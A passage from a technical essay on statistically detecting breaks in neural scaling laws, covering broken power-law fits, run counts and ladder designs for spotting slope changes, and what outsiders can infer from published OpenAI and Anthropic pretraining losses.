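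The formula shows why. Suppose the early bend on the invented curve has f1 = 0.1. Half a decade before the break, at 10^21.5 FLOP, the loss differs from that of an unbroken curve by about 0.00000004 nats. With seed noise of 0.003 nats, it would take around seven billion runs to reduce the standard error to that size. With f1 = 1, the difference is 0.010 nats, which is measurable. But a higher floor can imitate a break that gradual, so this difference would not show that a bend was coming.

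A scaling curve that is perfectly straight up to 10^23 FLOP is therefore no evidence against a sharp bend at 10^24. Repeating the smaller runs improves the estimate of the existing slope, which makes a bend easier to recognise once larger runs have crossed it, but it cannot predict the bend beforehand. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the fitted runs.

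They add that runs from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it, but in some of their examples the forecast was accurate even though only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the earlier points must have contributed, for instance by fixing the floor.

The experiment used one small task, with training-set size on the x-axis instead of compute, and the break was toward better performance. The exact figures of 415 and 720 don't apply to language models. The argument from the formula is more general because it depends only on the break being sharp.

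### Several kinds of scale at once

A curve in compute alone leaves out how a developer divided that compute between model size and data. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken power law to several inputs, such as parameters, training examples, training steps and the learning rate. For model size N and data D, the factor for one break becomes

(1 + (N^p·D^q/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f)

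The break now lies where N^p·D^q equals d, a line on a logarithmic chart of N against D. Two ladders with different ratios of tokens to parameters can cross it at different levels of compute. If the ratio changes partway up a ladder, the larger runs may cross a break that the smaller runs were not approaching.

The full formula adds terms for the limit that each input sets when everything else is plentiful, the error of random guessing, overfitting (when a model memorises its training data and does worse on new data), and badly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate. The fitting procedure takes 20,000 optimisation steps from each of 20 random starting points and penalises large exponents. As before, it uses runs set aside from the fit to choose the number of breaks, then includes those runs in the final fit.

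The new formula had the lowest extrapolation error on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Only two of the five formulas it was compared with came from other researchers: the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and an extension of it for repeated data. The other three were simplified versions of the new formula.

On the held-out part of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the new formula's typical error in log loss was 0.0038, compared with 0.0172 for the additive formula. At a loss of 2.00, these errors are about 0.008 and 0.034 nats. The late bend leaves a gap of 0.014 nats at 10^24 FLOP, which the additive formula's error would have hidden but the new formula's might not. A simpler version that kept the breaks but dropped the terms for overfitting and bad settings had an error of 0.0044, so most of the improvement on these runs came from the parts both versions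 share.

In an appendix, Caballero and colleagues test how many points the fit needs. They use sparse parity, a task in which a network has to discover which 4 of 40 input bits determine whether the answer is odd or even. They varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900 and report accurate extrapolation even from a small number. However, they present the results only as charts, without error figures, and a toy task that allows 900 points is very different from a ladder of ten expensive runs. In the original paper, they found that seven of the model sizes in OpenAI's GPT-3 family were enough to predict the eighth on some language tasks. On many others, results varied so much between seeds that they would have needed considerably more.

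A noiseless simulation again showed that, even with the extra inputs, the formula could predict the curve beyond each break only if the fitted points came close to it. On sparse parity, the network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, yet the formula predicted the later improvement from averages over more than 100 seeds.

### Can the formula fit noise?

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that their formula can fit any smooth curve in one variable if it has enough breaks. With ten runs, there are four more data points than parameters for a one-break law, and only one more for a two-break law. With so few extra points, a close fit is almost guaranteed, whether or not the curve has bent.

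They reply that a formula that fits noise should predict new runs badly, and theirs predicted them well. They compared it with four simpler formulas on a public benchmark of scaling curves, scoring each on its predictions for larger training sets left out of the fit. The broken power law had the lowest error on 50 of 72 image-classification curves and 15 of 20 language curves. Its advantage was small on the five curves for language-model loss, where the average error was 0.07%, compared with 0.10% for an ordinary power law with a floor.

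Other researchers have had mixed results with the broken power law. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on more data in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. The table shows their average errors in log units, where 0.05 means about 5%. The saturating form levels off both near random guessing and near the floor.

| Curves | Power law with a floor | Saturating form | Broken power law |
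|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image-classification curves | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| 44 language curves | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 192 curves from many language models | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| 16 curves that fall, rise and fall again | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 |

The broken law was by far the best of the three on curves that change direction, which the other two cannot represent. On the 192 language-model curves it was the worst, with nearly twice the error of an ordinary power law. Either fitting noise or a poor search for the constants could explain that result. There is some sign of a poor search, since on the 20 language curves that both papers used, Lee and colleagues' errors for the broken law were about twice those in the original paper.

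In *Practical Scaling Laws*, a two-break law also predicted the held-out runs with the most compute less accurately than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula did, on all five sets of language-model runs. On the Chinchilla runs, the broken law's error was 0.067 and the formula's was 0.023. Having only one input probably hurt the broken law more than the breaks did, because the runs varied in both model size and data. The saturating form, also limited to one input, had almost the same errors as the broken law.

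*RoboJEPA* compared four formulas with compute as their only input. On the larger models, the broken law's errors were about half those of an ordinary power law. The second-order law had even lower errors, with two fewer constants than the broken law. The unified formula beat the ordinary power law on the real robot but had the highest error of the four in simulation, though its main advantage requires more than one input.

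The formula can forecast held-out runs well, especially when the fitted runs have already passed an obvious break, as they had in most of the original paper's tests. This answers only part of the objection, because good forecasts do not show that each fitted break is real. A law with a small spurious break low on the curve may predict larger runs almost as well as a law without one, and an analyst who counted breaks would still report a bend.

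The standard fit also gives a single curve without showing how uncertain it is, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes of the one-break version it uses as a baseline. Lee and colleagues avoid committing to one set of breaks by training a neural network to predict a range of outcomes for a new curve. They trained it on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, many with breaks at random positions. Its average error on the 192 language-model curves was 0.027, about a quarter of the broken law's. Adding breaks to the artificial curves improved its forecasts on three of the four groups of data, which suggests that allowing for breaks is useful when the forecast doesn't depend on a single best fit. For curves that were still falling, however, they trained the network to assume that the current trend would continue, because they considered later breaks too hard to predict.

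## How many runs are needed, and how far apart in compute

Before training a scaling ladder, a developer can calculate how small a bend it could reveal. The calculation uses the number of runs n, the number of decades R they cover, the noise σ in log10 reducible loss (from repeated runs and the tuning search), the size of the slope change, and the share q of the range beyond the bend. We first assume the developer knows the floor and the changepoint.

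### The standard error of a change in slope

When an analyst fits a single straight line, the standard error of its slope is σ/√S, where S is the sum of the runs' squared distances from the middle of the ladder, in decades. For evenly spaced runs the average squared distance is R²/12, so S = nR²/12 and

standard error of a slope = √12·σ/(R√n) = 3.46σ/(R√n)

Doubling the range therefore helps as much as quadrupling the number of runs.

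A change in slope is harder to measure. It is the coefficient of max(0, x − c) in the two-segment model, and a straight line can fit much of that term. Only the part that a straight line can't fit is evidence of a bend. To find the size of that part, we can rescale x to run from 0 to 1, with the bend at 1 − q. The bend term, h, is then zero up to the bend and rises linearly to q at x = 1.

1. The mean of h is q²/2 and the mean of its square is q³/3, which gives a variance of q³/3 − q⁴/4.
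2. The covariance of h with x is q²(3 − 2q)/12. A straight line accounts for the square of this covariance divided by the variance of x, which is 1/12. That comes to q⁴(3 − 2q)²/12.
3. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves q³(1 − q)³/3.
4. Multiplying by nR² converts this average back into a sum over n runs, measured in decades. That sum replaces S.

The result is

standard error of the slope change = √3·σ/(R·√n·[q(1 − q)]^(3/2))

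For a bend halfway along the ladder, the standard error of the change in slope is 13.9σ/(R√n), four times that of a single slope. Measuring the change as precisely as a single slope therefore takes 16 times as many runs.

Late bends are much harder to detect. When q is small, the number of runs needed grows as 1/q³. One factor of 1/q arises because fewer runs lie beyond the bend. The other two arise because those runs are closer to the bend and so depart less from the old line, and the evidence each run provides grows with the square of its departure.

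The formula somewhat overestimates the standard error for short ladders with a run at each end. For the ten-run ladder in the earlier tests, with noise of 0.010 and a changepoint at 10^23.5 FLOP, it gives 0.017, while the exact value is 0.0135. Treating each run as covering half a step on either side removes nearly all of the difference.

### Run counts for the two invented bends

In a test at the 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true change must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, which makes 2.80 in total. The invented slope halves from 0.150 to 0.075, so the standard error can be at most 0.075/2.80, or about 0.027. Writing Δ for the change in slope and solving for n gives

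n = 3·(2.80·σ/(Δ·R))²/[q(1 − q)]³

The table applies this to ladders from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP. On a log scale, the early bend, at 10^22, is halfway along the range, and the late bend, at 10^23.6, has a tenth of the range beyond it. The first two noise figures correspond to seed noise of 0.003 and 0.008 nats at 10^24 FLOP. The third corresponds to about 0.014 nats, which seed noise and tuning error together could easily produce. The lower three rows use the earlier approximation for a refitted floor.

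| Floor | Noise σ | Bend at 10^22 | Bend at 10^23 | Bend at 10^23.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.0065 | Minimum | Minimum | 15 |
| Known | 0.0173 | 5 | 12 | 107 |
| Known | 0.03 | 15 | 36 | 320 |
| Refitted | 0.0065 | 9 | 8 | 26 |
| Refitted | 0.0173 | 63 | 58 | 180 |
| Refitted | 0.03 | 190 | 170 | 550 |

"Minimum" means that the formula gives fewer runs than a two-segment fit requires. The fit has three constants, so it needs at least three runs, and a few more if the developer has to estimate the noise from the scatter of those same runs. If the bend is half as large, with the slope falling from 0.150 to 0.1125, all the calculated numbers are four times as high.

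For the late bend, a ladder of five runs, one per decade of compute, would already have a standard error of 0.026, because one of its runs is at the very top. But that would be the only run beyond the bend, which is too few to establish a new slope. Even the 15 evenly spaced runs put only two beyond the bend, which is still not many.

Two other assumptions make the run counts too low. The multiplier of 2.80 assumes the noise is known. If the developer estimates the noise from the residuals, the wider t distribution raises a requirement of 15 runs to about 18. The calculation also assumes the changepoint is known. Searching for it raises the critical value, so the developer needs roughly a third more runs.

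Estimating the floor can have a much larger effect, multiplying the requirement by about 13 for the early bend, 5 for a bend at 10^23 and 1.7 for the late bend. The multiplier is smaller for later bends because the curvature from a wrong floor looks much more like a bend in the middle than one near the end. When the fit also estimates the floor, the early bend is no easier to detect than one at 10^23.

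The table uses the noise at 10^24 FLOP for every run, which is a conservative assumption. If seed noise is constant in nats, the true requirements are lower, especially for the early bend.

Experiments on translation models show the same effect of an extra constant. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained models on ten amounts of text, from 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs, and fitted

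L(D) = α·(1/D + C)^p

Here D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, p is the exponent, and C reflects the model's limited capacity, which flattens the curve when data is plentiful. To measure the noise, they drew five training sets at each of three small sizes and trained on each. Losses varied by up to 2%. They then simulated curves with 2% noise at every size and refitted the formula to each. The exponents from the simulated curves had a standard deviation of 0.02, while those fitted to the real data were about 0.28.

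For a plain power law with this noise, the single-slope formula gives a standard error of only about 0.0035. Most of the gap comes from having to estimate the constant C. With C at 0.057, a value Bansal and colleagues fitted for one of their models, the standard error of the exponent would be about 0.0065 if C were known and 0.020 if it had to be estimated. Not knowing C reduces precision about as much as losing nine-tenths of the runs. The 2% noise figure is probably too high for the larger training sets, where Bansal and colleagues expected less variation.

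### Why published rules of thumb give smaller numbers

Researchers who have tested how many models it takes to fit a scaling law usually arrive at far fewer than the larger figures in the table, because they were testing forecasts, where much larger errors are acceptable than when looking for a bend.

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, studied a law with five constants for image classifiers that had been pruned, meaning that some of their weights had been removed. From 4,301 pruned networks, Rosenfeld drew 30 random subsets at each of many sizes, refitted the law to each subset and checked it against all the networks. With 40 networks per subset, the average relative error of the fit and the spread of those errors each varied by about one percentage point between subsets. Rosenfeld expected that fewer networks would be enough if they were chosen deliberately instead of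 at random.

Forty points is a reasonable guide to how many a five-constant fit needs to be stable within the range of the data. But one percentage point is a lot when testing for a bend, since the late bend raises loss at 10^24 FLOP by only 0.7%. Error rates also varied by 3.4% when the same classifiers were retrained with different seeds, so a subtle bend in that law would have been very hard to find.

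*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected training losses for 485 published language models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them, predicting the largest model in each family from its smaller relatives. It calls five models "a safe bet" and adds that these can be small. For three families, GPT-3, Gopher and OPT, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest to within 10%.

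The best error they typically achieved was about 4%. On a loss of 2.00, that is 0.08 nats, which is about as much as the early bend adds at 10^24 FLOP and nearly six times as much as the late bend adds. Five models may therefore be enough to choose between two training methods that differ by 10%, but may still miss a halved slope.

### Where to put the runs

An evenly spaced ladder is a poor design for testing a bend whose position the developer already suspects. Suppose the suspected changepoint is in the middle of the range, and all the runs are at the bottom, the middle or the top. If the average log reducible losses of these three groups are y₁, y₂ and y₃, the estimated change in slope is

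d = (2/R)·(y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃)

The middle average has twice the weight of the others, so it should have twice as many runs. With runs split 1:2:1, the standard error is 8σ/(R√n), and the design needs a third as many runs as an even spread. The next table compares several designs for the early bend, with a known floor and σ = 0.03.

| Design | Standard error of the slope change | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
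| Evenly spread | 13.9σ/(R√n) | 15 |
| Five scales, equal numbers at each | 10.7σ/(R√n) | 9 |
| Three scales, equal numbers at each | 8.5σ/(R√n) | 6 |
| Three scales, 1:2:1 | 8.0σ/(R√n) | 5 |
| Both ends only | No estimate possible | None is enough |

The advantage over evenly spread runs grows as the bend gets closer to the top of the compute range. With the best allocation across three scales, the standard error is 2σ/(R√n·q(1 − q)). Half of the runs always go at the changepoint, and most of the rest go at whichever end is nearer to it. For the late bend, the best shares are 5% at 10^20 FLOP, 50% at 10^23.6 and 45% at 10^24. About 39 runs allocated this way give the same precision as 320 evenly spread ones, although nearly all of the 39 are large.

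These savings depend on guessing the changepoint correctly. Suppose the developer puts the middle group at 10^22 FLOP, but the slope halves at 10^23.6. The average slope of the upper half then changes by 0.015 instead of 0.075, and detecting it takes 25 times as many runs. With only three scales, the developer also can't locate a bend between them or distinguish it from gradual curvature. Nor can they estimate the floor, because the floor, level, slope and slope change are four unknowns. A three-scale design is useful for confirming a bend that earlier runs have suggested. For a first ladder, five or more scales are safer, and repeating each of them still saves runs compared with an even spread.

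Ladders designed for forecasting are particularly bad at revealing bends. Lourie and colleagues worked out how an error at each scale affects a forecast from a straight line on log-log axes. With four evenly spaced scales and a forecast one step beyond them, the results have weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, from smallest scale to largest. An error at the largest scale therefore shifts the forecast by its full amount, while an error at the second has no effect.

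They then calculated how to divide a fixed budget of tuning runs among the scales. If each step up takes four times as much compute per run, the top scale gets about a fifth fewer runs than the scale below it but 3.2 times as much compute, and the second scale gets a single run. This is sensible for forecasting along a straight line, where errors in the middle hardly matter, but a developer looking for a bend needs good measurements there. Lourie and colleagues left running such a design to future work, but their own comparison of transformer designs used three widely separated sizes, reasoning that these are more informative than many close together.

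A developer also has to choose the ratio of training tokens to parameters at each scale. If every run in the ladder uses the same ratio, the developer can't separate the effects of model size and data, but *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* proves that the runs still determine a simpler law with one floor, one multiplier and one exponent. That law is enough to test for a bend in compute, provided the frontier run uses the same ratio.

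If the target run may use a different ratio of training tokens to parameters from the ladder of smaller runs, the ladder needs at least two ratios that are far apart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows that adding ratios between the two extremes helps very little. One published design with six ratios from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter and another with four ratios from 20 to 200 both fell well short of the paper's threshold for separating the effects of model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed it comfortably.

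### Extra seeds or extra sizes

With 15 runs, a developer could train 15 model sizes once each or five sizes three times each. If all the noise comes from seeds and σ is 0.03, training five sizes three times gives a slightly more precise estimate of the early bend, with a standard error of 0.021 rather than 0.025, because more of the runs are at the ends of the size range.

The repeated runs also measure the noise without assuming anything about the curve. Fifteen single runs show the noise only through the residuals, which also include any error in the formula. Some public ladders already have repeats. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses three seeds per size for DataDecide models of 7 million to 1.28 billion parameters and for Delphi models of 447 million to 9.7 billion. Three seeds give a poor estimate of the noise at one size, but pooling seven such sizes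 gives 14 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for the standard deviation then runs from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate, much narrower than with five seeds at a single size.

Repeating runs at the same size doesn't remove tuning error, though, or the effect of an awkward choice of depth and width. If these errors are independent across sizes, 15 sizes become the better choice once the errors' standard deviation exceeds about half that of the seed noise. Tuning error can easily be that large, so most ladders benefit more from extra sizes than from repeats.

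Choshen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from published models. They advise training more models of different sizes instead of repeating seeds, so that each new run varies both size and seed. In their data, a single odd model could spoil a forecast, and adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse. Leaving models out one at a time did not reliably identify the odd one. In 58% of cases, removing the model that the others predicted worst gave a worse forecast for the largest model than removing any other model. An unusual loss is easier to recognise when the developer has trained several models of nearby sizes or repeats that run.

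A good compromise is to train most sizes once and repeat two or three of the smaller ones. The repeats measure seed noise with little extra compute, and the other runs show the shape of the curve.

Choshen and colleagues also recommend fitting a scaling law to checkpoints from throughout training, which greatly improved their forecasts. They drop the earliest checkpoints, and for OPT and Pythia, dropping those from the first 10 billion tokens cut errors from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. This method suits a law with separate terms for model size and data, because checkpoints show how one model's loss falls as it trains on more text.

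Checkpoints do not add much to n in the standard-error formula, however. If m checkpoints from a run have errors with a correlation of ρ, they are worth

m/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent measurements. Ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1. A developer who entered ten checkpoints from each of five runs as n = 50 would calculate a standard error about three times too small.

### Paying for range or for repetition

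So far every run has counted equally, but a run at 10^24 FLOP costs as much as 10,000 runs at 10^20. To get the smallest standard error for a given amount of compute, the number of runs at each scale should be proportional to

weight of that scale in the estimate / √(cost of one run)

For the early bend, with groups at 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, this gives 100 runs at the bottom and 20 in the middle for each run at the top. With one top run, the 121 runs use only 21% more compute than that run alone, and the standard error of the slope change is 0.55σ. Four runs split 1:2:1 would use about 2% more compute than the top run and have a standard error of σ. Adding more runs at the two lower levels would help little, because noise in the single top run alone keeps the standard error from falling below 0.50σ.

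A developer can also extend the ladder upwards. If the ladder covers *a* decades of compute below the bend and *b* above it, the number of evenly spread runs needed is proportional to R⁴/(*ab*)³, where R = *a* + *b*. The table applies this to the late bend at 10^23.6 FLOP, with σ = 0.03 at every scale and a known floor.

| Top of the ladder (FLOP) | Decades beyond the bend | Runs needed | Total compute (FLOP) |
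|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.4 | 320 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^24.6 | 1.0 | 36 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 | 1.4 | 18 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 10^25.6 | 2.0 | 10 | 5.2 × 10^25 |

The ladder that uses the least total compute stops about one decade past the bend. Up to that point, extending the ladder saves more compute by reducing the number of runs needed than it adds by making each run larger, but beyond it the added compute exceeds the savings. If noise is constant in nats, the best stopping point is slightly lower, at about 0.9 decades past the bend, because reducible loss keeps shrinking as compute increases.

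With less noise, adding runs within the existing range can instead take less compute than a single larger run. At σ = 0.0065, the 15 runs up to 10^24 FLOP use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, whereas a single run at 10^24.6 FLOP uses 4 × 10^24. This comparison assumes that the developer trusts the floor and the tuning.

Adding smaller runs that cover another decade of compute, from 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP, barely helps with a late bend, reducing the number of runs needed per decade by only about 6%. A wider range improves precision only if the same no-bend curve holds across all of it, and small runs may follow a different law. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* left out the smallest DataDecide sizes when fitting how far models trained with different seeds diverge, because the slope changes at those sizes.

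Recent work automates some of these choices. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) divides a fixed budget among candidate models, aiming to spend little on those unlikely to reach the frontier of lowest loss. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) choose runs one at a time. After each run, they refit the law from many starting guesses and keep several plausible fits. They then estimate how much each possible next run would reduce the uncertainty of the forecast at large scale, and divide that by the run's cost raised to the power 0.4. This uncertainty consists of the error within each plausible fit and the disagreement between fits.

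Choosing runs by how much information they provide matched or beat a fit to all the data on six of eight collections of existing runs, using 10% of the compute. The other two collections, whose runs varied less in compute, used 50%. Forecasts from the chosen runs had a mean R² of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the higher-compute half of each collection and 0.32 for the lower-compute half. An R² of 1 is a perfect forecast, and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

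Li and colleagues warn that their method may be less reliable if there is an abrupt change that the early runs do not show and the chosen law cannot represent. A new bend near the frontier would be such a change. A method that assumes a straight line will not use compute to check whether the line is straight, so the developer has to include a bent curve among the candidate laws from the start.

Planning in two stages is therefore safer. The first stage is an evenly spaced ladder, with some repeated runs at the bottom, and can suggest where a bend might be. The second concentrates new runs around that point. If the first stage pointed to 10^23.6 FLOP and σ were 0.03, four new runs at 10^20, six at 10^23.6 and two at 10^24.6 would give 80% power to detect a halving of the slope. They would use about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, a third less than the evenly spaced ladder in the table that uses the least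 compute. Testing only the new runs also avoids the need to correct for searching over changepoints, because the developer fixed the changepoint before training them. But the plan still assumes that the floor is known, and its two largest runs each use four times as much compute as the run that first seemed to depart from the trend.

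## What a handful of frontier runs can show

A forecaster or regulator who suspects that a developer's scaling curve has bent cannot order extra runs, and has only the frontier runs that the developer has already finished and described. There are usually few of them, with one seed each, and the training recipe changes from model to model. Their compute is often estimated. Any suspected bend also tends to be near the top of the compute range, because that is where the surprising run was.

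Waiting for larger runs to extend the compute range takes a long time. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 to 1.7 years. It may now take longer. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less. If better training recipes can keep advancing the frontier without more compute, new frontier models may keep arriving without extending the compute axis at all.

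### Five runs, two degrees of freedom

Suppose an analyst has five runs on the invented curve, spaced half an order of magnitude apart from 10^22.5 to 10^24.5 FLOP, and knows that the floor is 1.80. The slope halves at 10^23.6 FLOP, so two runs lie beyond the bend, which is more than is usual at the frontier.

If the analyst also knows the changepoint, the two-segment fit has three constants. Five runs then leave two degrees of freedom, or two independent pieces of information about the noise. That is so few that the noise estimate is very unreliable, so the change in slope has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. If the analyst has to estimate the changepoint too, one degree of freedom remains and the threshold rises to 12.7, even without accounting for the Davies problem. If the analyst also has to estimate the floor, the fit has five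 constants for five runs and can generally pass through every point.

For this layout, the standard error of the slope change is 2.6σ. With seed noise alone (σ = 0.0065), 4.3 standard errors come to 0.073, just below the true change of 0.075. With σ = 0.03, they come to 0.34, more than twice the original slope of 0.150. At that noise level, these five runs could establish a slowdown in improvement only if loss started rising steeply with compute.

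### Different recipes and guessed compute

The 0.03 figure allows for noise from seeds and tuning within a single recipe. Outsiders usually compare runs with different recipes, which adds recipe noise. A recipe twice as efficient reaches the loss the old one would have reached with twice the compute. At a slope of 0.15, that lowers log10 reducible loss by 0.15 × log10(2), or 0.045. The late bend raises it by only 0.030 at 10^24 FLOP.

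A mistake about compute also creates a false gap, because it moves the point sideways. If an outsider overestimates the compute of a 10^24 FLOP run by a factor of 1.6, a straight curve will appear to have exactly the gap that the late bend would produce.

Suppose recipe efficiency and estimated compute each have a standard deviation of a factor of two. Adding these variances to the tuning and seed noise gives a total standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.045² + 0.045²), or about 0.07. The table shows how often the five runs would reveal the halved slope if the analyst knew the changepoint and the floor.

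| What varies between runs | σ | Standard error of slope change | Chance of detecting the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.0065 | 0.017 | 64% |
| Seeds and tuning | 0.03 | 0.078 | 9% |
| Seeds, tuning, recipes and estimated compute | 0.07 | 0.18 | 6% |

With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test in the last row is barely responding to the bend.

Collecting more runs reduces this scatter, but errors in compute also bias the slope. Some of the runs that appear largest do so partly because somebody overestimated their compute, and some that appear smallest do so because somebody underestimated it. The estimates are therefore more spread out than the true values, while the losses are unchanged, and a line fitted to them is too shallow. With many runs, the slope becomes

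fitted slope = true slope × V/(V + U)

V is the variance of true log compute, and U is the variance of the errors in measuring it. Errors of a factor of two give U = 0.09. A true slope of 0.150 then appears as 0.140 if the runs are spread evenly over four orders of magnitude of compute, but as 0.072 if they cover only one. An analyst who compared a long historical trend with the latest order of magnitude would conclude that the slope had halved, even though the true slope was the same.

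With five runs spaced half an order of magnitude apart in compute, the bias is much smaller. It lowers the fitted slope from 0.150 to about 0.139 on average, which is too little to see in the scatter. The formula also assumes that the errors in the compute estimates are independent and centred on the truth. If an outsider overestimates every run's compute by the same factor, the whole line moves sideways and its slope stays the same. Such a bias is more likely to be misleading when older runs have published compute and newer ones have only guesses, because it then affects only the end of the curve where people are looking for a bend.

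### A prediction interval for one new run

When there is only one new run, the analyst can fit the no-bend line to the earlier runs and calculate where another run on that line should land 95% of the time:

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

Here ŷ is the forecast of log reducible loss at log compute x₀, and n is the number of earlier runs. x̄ is the average log compute of those runs, S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄, and s is their estimated scatter around the line. If the floor is known, t is the critical value for n − 2 degrees of freedom. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the new run's noise, 1/n for the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for the uncertainty in its slope.

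For five earlier runs spaced half a decade of compute apart, from 10^21.5 to 10^23.5 FLOP, S is 2.5 and t is 3.18. A new run at 10^24 FLOP is 1.5 decades above their average, so the root is √(1 + 0.2 + 0.9), or 1.45. With s = 0.03, the interval extends 3.18 × 0.03 × 1.45 = 0.138 either side of the forecast. If the fitted line matches the invented curve, it forecasts a reducible loss of 0.201, and the interval for the loss itself runs from 1.95 to 2.08. With the late bend, the run's loss would be 2.015, which is well inside that interval.

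With s = 0.0065, the upper limit is almost exactly 2.015. With s = 0.07, the interval runs from 1.90 to 2.22. The invented curve had reached 2.201 at 10^22 FLOP, so a new model trained with 100 times that compute could show no improvement and still fall within that interval.

A run above the interval is farther from the line than the assumed noise explains, but a loss spike, poor tuning or a wrong compute estimate could have put it there. Even if the cause is a bend, the new slope remains unknown. The late bend's gap of 0.030 fits a slope that halved at 10^23.6 FLOP and one that fell to zero at 10^23.8 equally well. It also fits a shift in level with no change in slope.

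More runs beyond the suspected point help separate these. The next table adds runs at 10^24, 10^24.5 and 10^25 FLOP to the same five earlier ones, with the changepoint known to be at 10^23.6. The fit in the last column also allows a shift in level at the changepoint.

| Runs beyond the bend | Standard error of slope change | With a possible shift in level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6σ | No estimate possible |
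| 2 | 1.9σ | 2.9σ |
| 3 | 1.3σ | 1.5σ |

After the late bend, the gap grows from 0.030 at the first of these runs to 0.068 at the second, whereas after a shift in level it stays at 0.030. If σ is 0.0065, the estimated slope change is four standard errors from zero by the second run, even if the fit allows for a shift in level. If σ is 0.03, it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero by the third. The third run also gives some protection against the second being a fluke. Repeating the run at 10^24 FLOP would show whether the original result was unlucky, but would not distinguish a bend from a shift in level.

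### Significant results exaggerate the bend

If the analyst knows the noise level exactly in the earlier example of five runs that straddle the bend, with σ = 0.03, the threshold falls to 1.96 standard errors. The test then detects the halved slope 16% of the time.

A non-significant result is then almost no evidence against a bend. It occurs on 95% of straight curves and 84% of bent ones, so someone who initially thought a bend was 50% likely should lower that only to 47%. A signal too weak to rely on can also turn out to be right. The evaluation group METR suspected from six data points that the length of tasks AI can complete had begun to grow faster, and *metr time horizons now 10x year* describes how later data confirmed it.

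A significant result is misleading too, because it exaggerates the flattening. The estimated change has to be at least 1.96 × 0.078, or 0.153, to reach significance. That is twice the true change and slightly more than the whole original slope, so whenever this test detects the flattening, the estimate suggests that extra compute has stopped helping altogether. The average significant estimate is about 2.6 times the true change.

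In *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014), Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude, and a significant estimate with the wrong sign a type S error. With σ = 0.07, significant estimates of the slope change would be nearly six times too large on average, and about one in eight would indicate that the curve had become steeper. Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating these risks from a plausible effect size based on outside evidence, because the new estimate may already be exaggerated.

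A developer with a same-recipe ladder of runs up to the frontier can detect a bend much more reliably than an outsider. It knows the compute from its training logs, has no recipe noise, and can estimate the noise from repeated small runs. If tuning error is negligible and σ is 0.0065, the same five-run layout detects the late bend about 99% of the time, compared with 6% for the outsider. Both calculations assume a known floor. The developer has to rebuild the ladder after a substantial change of recipe, which is expensive.

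### The losses OpenAI and Anthropic published

Frontier developers seldom publish their losses. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which calls loss by another name, log-perplexity. He hoped developers would use it to set shared limits on AI development. The figures are for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning trains it to reason and carry out tasks. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

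The first two OpenAI figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and 机器之心 reports the rest from the companies' charts.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
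| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this point to Kaplan.

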